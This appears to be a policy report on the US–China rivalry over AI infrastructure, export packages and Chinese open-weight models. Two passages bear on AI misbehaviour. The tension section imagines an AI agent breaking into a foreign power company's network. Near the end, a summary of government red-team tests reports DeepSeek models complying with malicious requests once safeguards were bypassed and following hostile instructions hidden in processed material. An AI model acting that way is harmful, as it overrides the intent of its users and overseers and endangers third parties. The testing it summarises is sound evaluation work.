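# US–China competition over AI infrastructure and products, and whether dialogue can reduce the tension

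## What countries are competing for, and why

The United States and China are the main rivals in an international competition over artificial intelligence (AI). Governments want the data centres and chips that AI runs on to be within their borders, and they want other countries to buy their companies' AI products. Smaller states take part mostly as hosts and customers, though some hope to become suppliers. The American and Chinese governments have held talks about AI, first in 2024 and again in 2026, but specialists disagree about whether such talks make the rivalry easier to manage.

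### The AI stack

An AI service depends on several layers, each resting on the one below, which people in the field call the AI stack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, repeats a common description of the stack as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications.

Energy is the lowest layer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates in its data-centre directory entry *Huawei Horinger* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. The next layer is chips, processors that do very many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia supplies more of them than anyone else, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. Companies install the chips by the thousand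 in data centres, which are the infrastructure layer. They either use the processing power, usually called compute, themselves or rent it out over the internet.

Developers use compute and large amounts of data to train a model, a program that learns to write, translate or code. Running the trained model for users also takes compute, though the hardware can be less powerful. The top layer is applications, such as chatbots or hospital software, which customers see directly. Security, meaning the protection of models and customers' data, matters at every level.

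No country leads in every area. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compared China with the "G7+", roughly the large advanced democracies and their partners. They judged China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. They judged the G7+ dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital applications, with a slight edge in connectivity, and called AI models a tie. So each side has something the other needs, and neither can easily do without the rest of the world. Brookings (2026), the Washington think tank, therefore recommends "managed interdependence" over self-sufficiency. It says governments should map what they depend on at each layer, buy from more suppliers, and insist on systems that work together.

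### Hosting the machines and selling the products

Countries are competing over where AI infrastructure is located and whose AI products the world uses. A country can do well in the first contest and badly in the second.

The clearest evidence comes from *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a University of Oxford paper by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, which asks who controls compute at three levels: the territory it sits on, the nationality of the company that owns the data centre, and the nationality of the company that sold the chips. The nine large American, Chinese and European cloud providers it examined had 225 "cloud regions", or clusters of linked data centres, and 132 of these contained AI chips, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported. The European Union hosts 27 of those 132, the United States 26 and China 22. But American companies run 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European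 companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Most of the chips, wherever they are, come from Nvidia.

The United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to meet government requests for data wherever it is stored, so a data centre abroad with an American operator is subject to both American law and the host country's. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common this is from 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. It found American operators in 18% of them, but these were larger projects that made up 48% of the total investment. The estimate is rough because data collection stopped in 2024, the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total, and they think they undercounted Chinese operators.

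Many governments now say they want sovereign AI, meaning compute, models or data under their own control. Stanford HAI's *Sovereignty for Sale* describes a growing market for sovereign AI, in which large American technology firms are adapting their products for foreign governments. A government that buys such a product may get a data centre on its territory, while the American firm keeps that government as a customer.

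The United States is far ahead of China in revenue from AI products. Rhodium put the annual recurring revenue of all China's AI models at about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of what the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic together report, according to Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*. Revenue understates China's reach, though, because many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, often without paying the developer.

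### The motives

Revenue is the most obvious motive. Deloitte reported, for example, that Nvidia predicted $20 billion of chip sales for sovereign data centres in 2025, twice as much as the year before. Selling to more customers also lets a company spread the cost of chips and training more widely.

Governments also want AI for their armed forces and intelligence services. The Oxford Internet Institute noted that the British agencies GCHQ and MI5 reportedly store their secrets on Amazon's platform. This shows that commercial infrastructure is useful to intelligence agencies but can make them dependent on a foreign supplier.

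Countries also compete for that dependence, because a state whose companies supply the chips or run the data centres can ask for things in return. Lehdonvirta has compared such a state's position to that of an oil producer. According to The Decoder, the United Arab Emirates kept out Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products.

Buyers may see the same relationship as a risk. According to CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains*, access to foreign AI "can be conditioned, restricted, or revoked". In June 2026 an American export-control order forced Anthropic to temporarily switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide. Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox* uses this episode to argue that governments should decide layer by layer what to own and where to trust a partner.

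The United States and China are also competing to set technical standards, which takes longer. If enough countries build on one supplier's chips and software, that supplier's methods tend to become the standard. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which CSET quotes, predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards and gain economically and militarily.

Finally, countries compete for jobs, growth and prestige at home. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* lists local employment and investment among the reasons for hosting data centres. Spending on AI equipment and buildings made up nearly half of American economic growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Caixin Global's *America risks an AI bubble while China risks falling behind* (2026).

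These motives differ in how far one country's gain is another's loss. Military advantage is relative by definition, because a country can only have it over a rival. Leverage is nearly as relative. A supplier can put much more pressure on a customer that has no alternative, so whenever a buyer protects itself against being cut off, some seller loses a little influence. Standards are a mixed case, because everyone who uses a common standard benefits from it, but the company that designed it has a head start.

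Countries have much more room for mutual gain in revenue, jobs and growth. The commentary in Caixin Global argues that AI creates far more value than its developers can capture, and that the rest spills over into the wider economy. A hospital in Brazil can use an American or Chinese model to diagnose patients better without making anyone else worse off. Companies still compete for the same contracts, but in a growing market.

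A chip shortage currently makes conflict more likely even when countries have these milder motives. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, found that chip production had become the binding constraint on building compute, and new factories take years to build. While the shortage lasts, every chip one country gets is unavailable to the others. Motives are also hard to judge from outside, because a data centre built to earn money can also train a military model. A rival that prepares for the worse possibility will then look threatening itself, a pattern that international relations scholars call the security dilemma.

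### Who has what

How much compute each country has depends on whether one counts chips by location or by ownership. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the newest figures, from October 2026. It combines customs records of chip shipments with an estimate of China's own production to show where chips have ended up since 2022. For ownership, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides estimated sales of the leading chips among buyers, using company accounts and analysts' estimates.

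A different pair of figures, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, is still widely quoted. These figures match *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled a dataset of individual machines and compared their performance as of March 2025. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked individual facilities to measure something broader, the power capacity of data centres of every kind.

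| What is counted | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by destination, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five largest firms only) | just over 5% | the remainder, including other US firms | Epoch AI |
| AI supercomputer performance by location, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | about 10% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
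| Capacity of all data centres, 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW | about 31 GW | Everlyn and colleagues |

The first and third rows rely on methods that have little in common, so the difference between 15% and 10% does not show a Chinese decline. The Chinese figures are also the least reliable. Federal Reserve (2026) staff used Epoch AI-verified data on Chinese systems and treated the figures as a lower bound, and Everlyn and colleagues noted that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

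The ownership figure omits chips smuggled past American controls and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, both of which matter considerably in this rivalry. Epoch AI's median estimate for the smuggled chips is 660,000 "H100-equivalents" through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit of computing power. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the median would add three or four percentage points to China's share. That is a large increase for China, but even doubling its share would leave the United States far ahead.

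China has more than two fifths of the American data-centre capacity but only about a seventh of the American AI compute. Part of this gap comes from counting ordinary data centres alongside AI ones. The rest seems to come from a shortage of chips. Everlyn and colleagues report that China routinely finishes a 100-megawatt facility in under a year and that many of its data centres have space to spare, but American export controls (rules that forbid or license the sale of a technology abroad) limit the supply of chips to put in them. Huawei's Horinger site, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

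Most countries don't appear in such tables. The Oxford researchers found AI chips in the public clouds of 33 countries. The hardware in 24 of them was good enough to train models, while the other nine could only run models already trained. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. The OECD points out that this method doesn't show how many chips each country has. It also leaves out private clusters, government supercomputers and small local providers. The true number of countries with some AI compute is therefore probably higher than 33, but there is little reason to think the missing ones have much.

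Planned spending suggests that the American lead will last. At the end of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend a combined $720–740 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The rating agency Moody's projected more than $785 billion for six American companies and about $140 billion for the leading Chinese ones, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Rhodium's survey of 13 listed Chinese firms gave nearly the same Chinese figure, 932 billion yuan or $139 billion, but left out TikTok's owner ByteDance, a very large spender that is not listed. Rhodium put the Chinese build-out at 15–20% of the American level. For 2025 it had estimated a tenfold gap, as BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reported. If the two estimates are comparable, China is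 narrowing the proportional gap but remains far behind.

Beijing plans to spend 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres with at least 80% domestic chips. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, put that at roughly $60 billion a year and called it "peanuts" beside the American companies' budgets. Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion in future commitments by five American companies. That total needs care because some of the leases run for 30 years and it includes consumer devices and content licences, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of the count.

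### What counts as tension

Two rivals that spend heavily are competing, but they can compete hard and remain on tolerable terms. Tension is more specific than competition, and in this rivalry it has four signs.

The most visible sign of rising tension is a new restriction, or retaliation for one. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access, which lets Chinese companies use advanced Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres over the internet. By December 2 Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The American rule counts as a rise in tension, but the companies' response is better described as adjustment, since they still need processing power. Retaliation would be a measure by the Chinese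 government, such as a ban or an export restriction.

Hostile public claims are another sign, especially when officials accuse the other side of theft, sabotage or bad faith. A third is broken contact, such as cancelled meetings, delegations that don't travel and unanswered phone calls.

The fourth is the risk that one government misreads an incident. Suppose an AI agent running on servers in one country breaks into a power company's network in the other. The second government may have only hours to decide whether the breach is an attack, a crime or a malfunction. Nobody can observe this risk directly, but outsiders can check whether the two governments have agreed on a way to warn each other, whether officials use it, and whether each side believes the other's warnings.

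The four signs can change independently. Two governments can resume meetings and still keep adding restrictions, and public insults can fade while the risk of misreading an incident stays the same.

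## The American programme to export AI packages

Governments have long helped their companies win contracts abroad through embassies, trade missions and export credit. The American AI Exports Program gives AI companies the same help, but has them combine their products into one package. President Trump ordered it on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the program's goal as advancing American leadership in AI and making other countries less dependent on AI from foreign adversaries. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Trump also wrote in the order of securing "our continued technological dominance". A country that buys the package will probably come to depend on the United States instead, since few countries can build the whole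 stack themselves.

### What goes into a package

The Commerce Department runs the programme through its export-promotion agency, the International Trade Administration, whose *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules. A full-stack export package must cover five layers: hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, networking and cloud services; data pipelines and labelling systems, which collect, clean and tag data; AI models; security; and applications for fields such as healthcare or farming. Electricity, usually shown as the bottom layer of the stack, isn't one of the five; a consortium may discuss energy in its proposal but doesn't have to supply any.

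Several companies form a consortium to supply a package, and it must include the largest supplier by value in each layer. An American "anchor member" leads the consortium, and subsidiaries of foreign companies can't take that role. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that offers all five layers and doesn't need a buyer when it applies. An "on-demand" consortium forms around a particular deal and supplies only the layers the deal requires.

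Commerce excludes any member, subcontractor or local partner that is based in a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, or that has majority owners there. It also excludes Chinese open-weight models, even if an American company installs and runs them. Companies from other countries can join, within limits. The owner of the model must normally be at least 51% American, although an American company can build a package around, say, a French open-weight model. In exceptional cases a foreign company may supply the main hardware or the model as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its own country.

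At least 51% of the hardware's value should come from manufacturing in the United States. Some consortia may find this hard to reach because the industry relies heavily on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The Commerce Department therefore treats the figure as a presumption, so a package that falls short can still qualify.

The Secretary of Commerce decides whether each proposal is in the national interest, after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. They consider whether each proposal follows the rules and serves the order's goals, and how it would affect national security and cybersecurity. The programme has no scoring formula and no limit on the number of winners. A proposal has a stronger case if it targets a buyer who is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, so the rivalry with China is part of the selection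 criteria.

### What the government gives

Commerce designates a successful package and adds it to a menu that American officials show to foreign buyers. Those officials can introduce the consortium to ministers and argue for its bid. The consortium's export licence applications can get priority review. It can also ask for federal financial support, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance.

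The Commerce Department states that designation does not guarantee a licence, financing, any particular form of advocacy or a customer. The American AI Exports Program offers modest help with financing. Its *Accelerating American AI across the world* says staff will "help route and expedite financing requests to the right agencies". Those agencies then apply their own lending standards.

Advocacy may be worth more, but its value is hard to measure. In *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce credits government advocacy with $383 billion of deals since January 2025, more than five times the figure for the same period of the Biden administration. That total covers all kinds of exports, and it doesn't show how many of the contracts American companies would have won without help. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026),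 in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, raise the same doubt about the AI programme. They want the administration to use it as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that the industry would pursue anyway. The doubt is serious because American cloud companies and Nvidia already sell all over the world.

### The record so far

Commerce launched the programme on 21 October 2025, the last day of the 90-day period set by the order. It then asked companies for comments and in November extended the comment period at their request, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* (2025). Pre-set consortia could apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026.

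The programme received 78 applications, the agency announced in July. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times the number the department had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that Commerce and the State Department were short of staff for their growing commercial work.

The department had planned to decide on each application within about 60 days of finding it complete, which meant by late September, but it did not name the first 33 consortia until 16 November. By then the administration had begun calling AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the programme's official name is now the American SI Exports Program. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead the 33 consortia, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

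A "full-stack" package can use existing cloud infrastructure instead of a large shipment of servers. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs on the business-software company's existing cloud platform. A Salesforce product manages the data, and customers can use the company's own models or other developers'. This may be enough for a government that mainly wants office software, but it would do little for one that wants its own compute.

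The programme's visible result so far is a list of approved sellers. Press coverage of the November announcement mentions no completed sale or federal loan, and Prokerala notes that selection gives access to support but is not an export contract. The on-demand route opened for applications only on 30 November.

Larger deals are happening outside the export programme. In late November the United States agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). This agreement between two governments covers one layer of the stack, and the department presents it as a partnership with Qatar, not as the sale of a designated package, so it doesn't count as a success of the programme.

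The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-November that the administration also planned to name more than two dozen AI companies, including Nvidia and OpenAI, as "national champions" to help them compete abroad with Chinese rivals. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'*.

### From the menu to a running system

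There is no known sale to examine, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a country of 20 million people wants an AI assistant for its clinics and tax offices. It should work in the national language and run on servers inside the country. A commercial officer at the American embassy shows the ministry the available packages, and the ministry likes one from a consortium led by a cloud company. A Chinese company has also made an offer. The ministry's bargaining position is strongest at this point, because two sellers want the contract and it has not committed to either.

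The ministry and the consortium then negotiate the price and terms, which Commerce doesn't set. The ministry can buy only some of the layers. Its most important decision is who will own and run the data centre. If the cloud company does, the ministry rents capacity, and its data also come under American law. If the ministry owns the machines, it has more control, but it needs engineers and much more money upfront.

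The chips come next, and for some destinations the exporter needs an American licence to ship them. The American government may give the consortium's application priority, but it can still refuse the licence or set conditions on who may use the machines. The ministry now depends on that government as well as on the seller, and will face the same licensing decision whenever it wants more chips. If an American agency lends part of the price, the country may still be repaying the loan when the equipment is out of date.

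During construction, the ministry has to secure an electricity supply. The consortium then connects the clinics' and tax offices' records to its data pipeline, adapts a model to the national language and builds the applications. This stage probably creates the deepest dependence, though it is easy to overlook when signing the contract. The records end up in the seller's formats, and the staff learn the seller's tools. The ministry can use a closed model only as long as the developer provides it, but it can keep a copy of an open-weight model and go on running it after a dispute, provided that it also controls the machines.

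A few years later, the chips are ageing and the ministry wants new ones. It can invite other bids, but a new supplier would have to move the data and rewrite the applications, so the existing supplier can charge a good deal more before switching becomes worthwhile. The existing supplier also has something to lose, especially if it owns a building full of equipment that it can't easily move, and it will want business from neighbouring countries. The ministry could have protected itself most cheaply in the first contract, for example by asking for an open-weight model and for data in formats that other suppliers can read.

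### The case for the programme

The same dependence is a large part of the programme's appeal to Washington. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt hoped that the next generation of AI infrastructure would rest on "American technology, standards, and values". This could happen in the imagined country without a treaty, because local programmers would learn the tools that the clinics use, and the next ministry to buy an AI system would want one that works with those tools.

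The argument is sound, but American companies run most of the cloud regions with AI chips and had much of this advantage before the programme existed. The programme can add most in countries those companies have barely reached, and a fair test will be whether the consortia sell anything there.

Supporters can also argue that foreign sales pay for research and the next generation of chips. This argument is weaker for now because the sales are relatively small. Nvidia's predicted sales for sovereign data centres in 2025 are less than 3% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026. Sales to governments would have to grow greatly to change how much research the American industry can afford.

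### What the critics say

A pre-set package may not suit the country that buys it, because the consortium designs it before it has a customer. A health service whose clinics have unreliable internet connections needs something different from one in Singapore. Training for local staff is also optional in a proposal. The Commerce Department can reasonably reply that consortia may use local partners, that buyers needn't take every layer, and that on-demand consortia can tailor a deal. But the department put the standard product first. It announced both kinds of consortium in March, in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), and opened the tailored route eight months later.

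Another complaint is that the American government promotes AI exports and restricts them at the same time. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced new limits on chip sales on the day it named the 33 consortia. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. A consortium chosen for the programme could therefore find a buyer in Brazil and still have to wait for a licence before delivering the chips.

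The reply is that the two policies are compatible, because buyers get American chips and China doesn't. The rule also exempts chips going to companies with American headquarters if they meet reporting requirements. This removes much of the conflict for American sellers, but it is worse for buyers who want control. An American cloud company can ship chips to its own data centre in Brazil without this licence, while a Brazilian company that wants to own the same machines needs one. The rule favours the arrangement that leaves the host country more dependent.

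Buyers' main objection is that Washington could cut off their access. After the June 2026 order to Anthropic, a national service built on either of the affected models would have stopped working, whatever its contract said, unless it had a substitute ready.

Defenders of the programme reasonably reply that the United States has a commercial reason to be reliable, because cutting off one customer would frighten the others, and that a Chinese supplier could cut a buyer off too. But the June order shows that commercial reasons don't always prevail in Washington. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, describes the American offer as a "sovereign AI stack". This overstates the buyer's independence, since the chips may need American licences and the model may stay under an American company's control.

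A cautious government might keep a Chinese supplier in reserve, but American officials have considered making this harder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reported in August on a draft letter warning 35 countries that had signed American-led AI agreements that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. If Washington enforced this strictly, a government might lose the competing offer that gave it bargaining power. But it could also stay out of China's diplomatic framework and still ask a Chinese company for a price.

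## China's AI offer to other countries

Four leading Chinese developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, publish many of their models as open-weight, so other governments can download them for free. The paid parts of China's offer include access to models hosted by Chinese companies, cloud computing that Alibaba and Huawei rent out abroad, and Huawei's AI chips. The Chinese government adds training places and a new international organisation. A buyer can take one part without the rest, and nobody has to form a consortium, which the American programme requires.

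### What China offers

AI models have spread further than any other part of China's offer. Alibaba has released more than 460 models in its Qwen family, and other developers have built over 300,000 variants of them, according to Bloomberg (Rai, 2026). A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run if it is large. Developers measure size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters fits on a good laptop, but Moonshot's Kimi K3, unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. At one byte each, those parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips.

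K3 also showed how close Chinese models had come to American ones. In blind tests by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model of the time for one kind of task, building the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The broader claim that K3 performs nearly as well as Anthropic's Fable 5 came from Moonshot itself, according to Gordon's *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026).

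Customers who lack the chips to run a model can pay a hosting company for each use. Chinese models are cheap to host partly because of their design. Asia Times (2026) describes a technique called mixture of experts, in which each query passes through only the most relevant parts of a model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. Open weights lower prices further because any cloud company can host the same model and undercut the others.

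Huawei's chips have spread much less abroad. The company showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a large AI computing system, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). Reliable figures for its chip exports are hard to find, and the best-known foreign deal collapsed within a day. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew the remark. The US Commerce Department had warned the previous week that using Ascend chips anywhere could break American export rules.

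Chinese cloud companies are better established abroad. The Oxford figures imply that these companies run at least 17 cloud regions with AI chips outside China. Many of those regions probably use Nvidia chips, so a customer can buy a Chinese cloud service and still depend on American hardware.

The government's own contribution is modest so far. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years, or about a thousand a year for countries with most of the world's population. He also promised AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU. He mentioned no loans or sums of money, though Chinese state banks have often lent to countries that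 buy Huawei telephone networks and could finance data centres in the same way.

### Why a ministry might choose a Chinese model

In the earlier example of a country of 20 million people that wants an AI assistant for its clinics and tax offices, engineers can download a Qwen model in an afternoon, along with a French and an American one, without a contract, diplomatic help or an export licence. They can then test all three on real questions in the national language. If Qwen does best, they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples from the clinics. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than training a model from scratch, and the patients' records can stay in the building.

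The ministry then installs the adapted model on its own servers. It pays for machines, electricity and engineers, but under a permissive licence it owes Alibaba nothing, however many people use the assistant. Its own security experts can also inspect the model, which they could not do this way with a closed one.

In return, the ministry takes on work that a cloud company would do for a fee, such as repairing faults and defending the system against attackers. Many ministries don't have the engineers for this. They could rent a hosted version instead, but then the host sees their questions and can end the service. If the host is a Chinese company, Chinese law on access to data also applies.

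American and European open-weight models offer the same independence, so Chinese models have to compete on quality, price or range. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that cheap, open American alternatives are lacking.

China gains less from the ministry's choice than an American cloud company would from a contract. Alibaba earns no fee, which helps explain why Chinese models bring in so little revenue despite their reach. Nobody in Beijing can switch off the ministry's copy. But China does gain influence, as the United States would from an American package, because local programmers who have learned to work with Qwen will tend to choose it again. Schaefer calls the popularity of Chinese open models a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack".

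Customers can replace a Chinese open model by downloading another, so "dependency" is a strong word for their position. Their engineers must repeat the fine-tuning and testing, but they don't have to replace the machines. China's main leverage is over future versions, since users eventually want a better model. In the same forum, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, noted media reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open models.

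Chinese companies could also earn money by selling services for a free model. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, has predicted that firms that install systems, connect data and collect annual fees will earn more than the model makers, Asia Times reported. Zhu was talking about Chinese factories, but a foreign government ministry needs much the same services.

### How far the models have spread

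Most of the evidence on adoption comes from Hugging Face, an American website where developers publish and download models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there from November 2023. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, including 942 million for Qwen, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. The report also counted variants built and published by other developers. In February 2026, 70% of new variants were based on a Chinese model.

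A download in these figures is any request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that fetches one copy and serves a million customers adds one. About three quarters of the downloads are of small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters. When Lambert and Brand compared large models with others of similar size, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had exceptionally high downloads and DeepSeek V3.2 was well below the norm. The figures sort models by the developer's country, not the user's, so they don't show how many of the downloads came from China itself.

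Other download counts differ widely. Hugging Face (2026) put Chinese models at 41% of its downloads over the past year, while Lambert and Brand's *The ATOM Report* put them at 56% of cumulative downloads. The figures probably differ because Hugging Face counts models of every kind and *The ATOM Report* counts only language models. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) gives 10 billion downloads for all Chinese open models but doesn't explain how they were counted.

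Sources disagree about the period covered by Qwen's figure of 3 billion downloads. Rai reported more than 3 billion in six months, but CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms, with about 2 billion from Hugging Face in 2026. A cumulative total fits better with the 942 million downloads that Lambert and Brand had recorded by March.

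Marketplaces for hosted models measure use more directly because they count tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A 2025 study by OpenRouter, one such marketplace, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open models had risen from 1.2% of all OpenRouter tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30%, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Lambert and Brand looked only at OpenRouter's ten most popular open models each month and found that the Chinese share had risen to 72.7% by January 2026.

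The headline's "global usage" is misleading because OpenRouter serves mainly developers who like to compare models and prices. Its data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, as well as everyone who runs a downloaded copy of a model. Counting the companies would lower the Chinese share, while counting the downloaded copies would probably raise it.

Scientific papers are a rare source of evidence on who uses language models. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for models that researchers had used in their work, and trained software to filter out passing mentions, which left about 157,000 papers. Among those that relied on a single model family, where the choice best indicates preference, 44% used OpenAI's GPT models and 22% used Qwen in the first half of 2026.

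After statistical adjustment, 37.1% of papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Open-weight models from outside China appeared in 18.5% of that second group. So much of the Chinese models' use in science comes from Chinese scientists. These figures may not reflect what ministries and businesses use, and they lag behind current use because papers appear months after the work.

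Evidence on ordinary users by country is more limited. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft is a competitor, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's popularity. Together, the measures support a Chinese lead among open-weight models, while American closed models still account for most measured paid use.

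### The 28 partnerships and the new organisation

Beijing has tried to turn this popularity into diplomatic support. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement on 16 July to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Asia Times reported that China had "forged AI partnerships with 28 nations" at the Shanghai conference in July. Those 28 are probably the other signatories, but the ministry describes a single agreement rather than separate partnerships, and it mentions no purchases of Chinese chips or models.

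China had proposed the organisation a year earlier. The agreement establishes it as an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, to promote cooperation on AI and its governance. It is outside the United Nations system (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing and Xi's speech stressed the UN's importance.

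The founding members of the global AI co-operation body include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members. China was the first to ratify the agreement, and the organisation was still preparing to start work, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

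Two members, Brazil and Indonesia, are also among the five countries under the new American licence rule for advanced chips. This gives both governments a reason to want a second supplier, though it doesn't mean that Washington was punishing them for joining, since the rule's stated purpose is to prevent diversion of the chips.

Schaefer sees WAICO as a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. Many of them can't afford the best American models and had no part in writing the existing rules. Schaefer also points out that China's earlier technology organisations have rarely succeeded, and wants to see a broader membership before taking this one seriously. The July conference drew representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), so most of those represented did not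 sign.

### American objections and Chinese replies

American officials object that Chinese models carry Chinese censorship and are easier to misuse. The most detailed official evidence comes from September 2025 tests of three DeepSeek models by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models in the comparison. When testers used a common trick to get around the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. It was also twelve times as likely as the American models to follow hostile instructions hidden in material it was processing for a user.

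These differences are large, but they were reported by a department that promotes American AI exports, and the models are now old. A ministry can run its own tests on the model it means to use. It can also retrain an open-weight model that gives slanted answers about topics such as Taiwan, if someone notices the slant. Xi responded to such worries in general terms. He said in the speech that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations, and he opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would apply the diversity principle to Taiwan, which is building its own model to depend less on Chinese ones.

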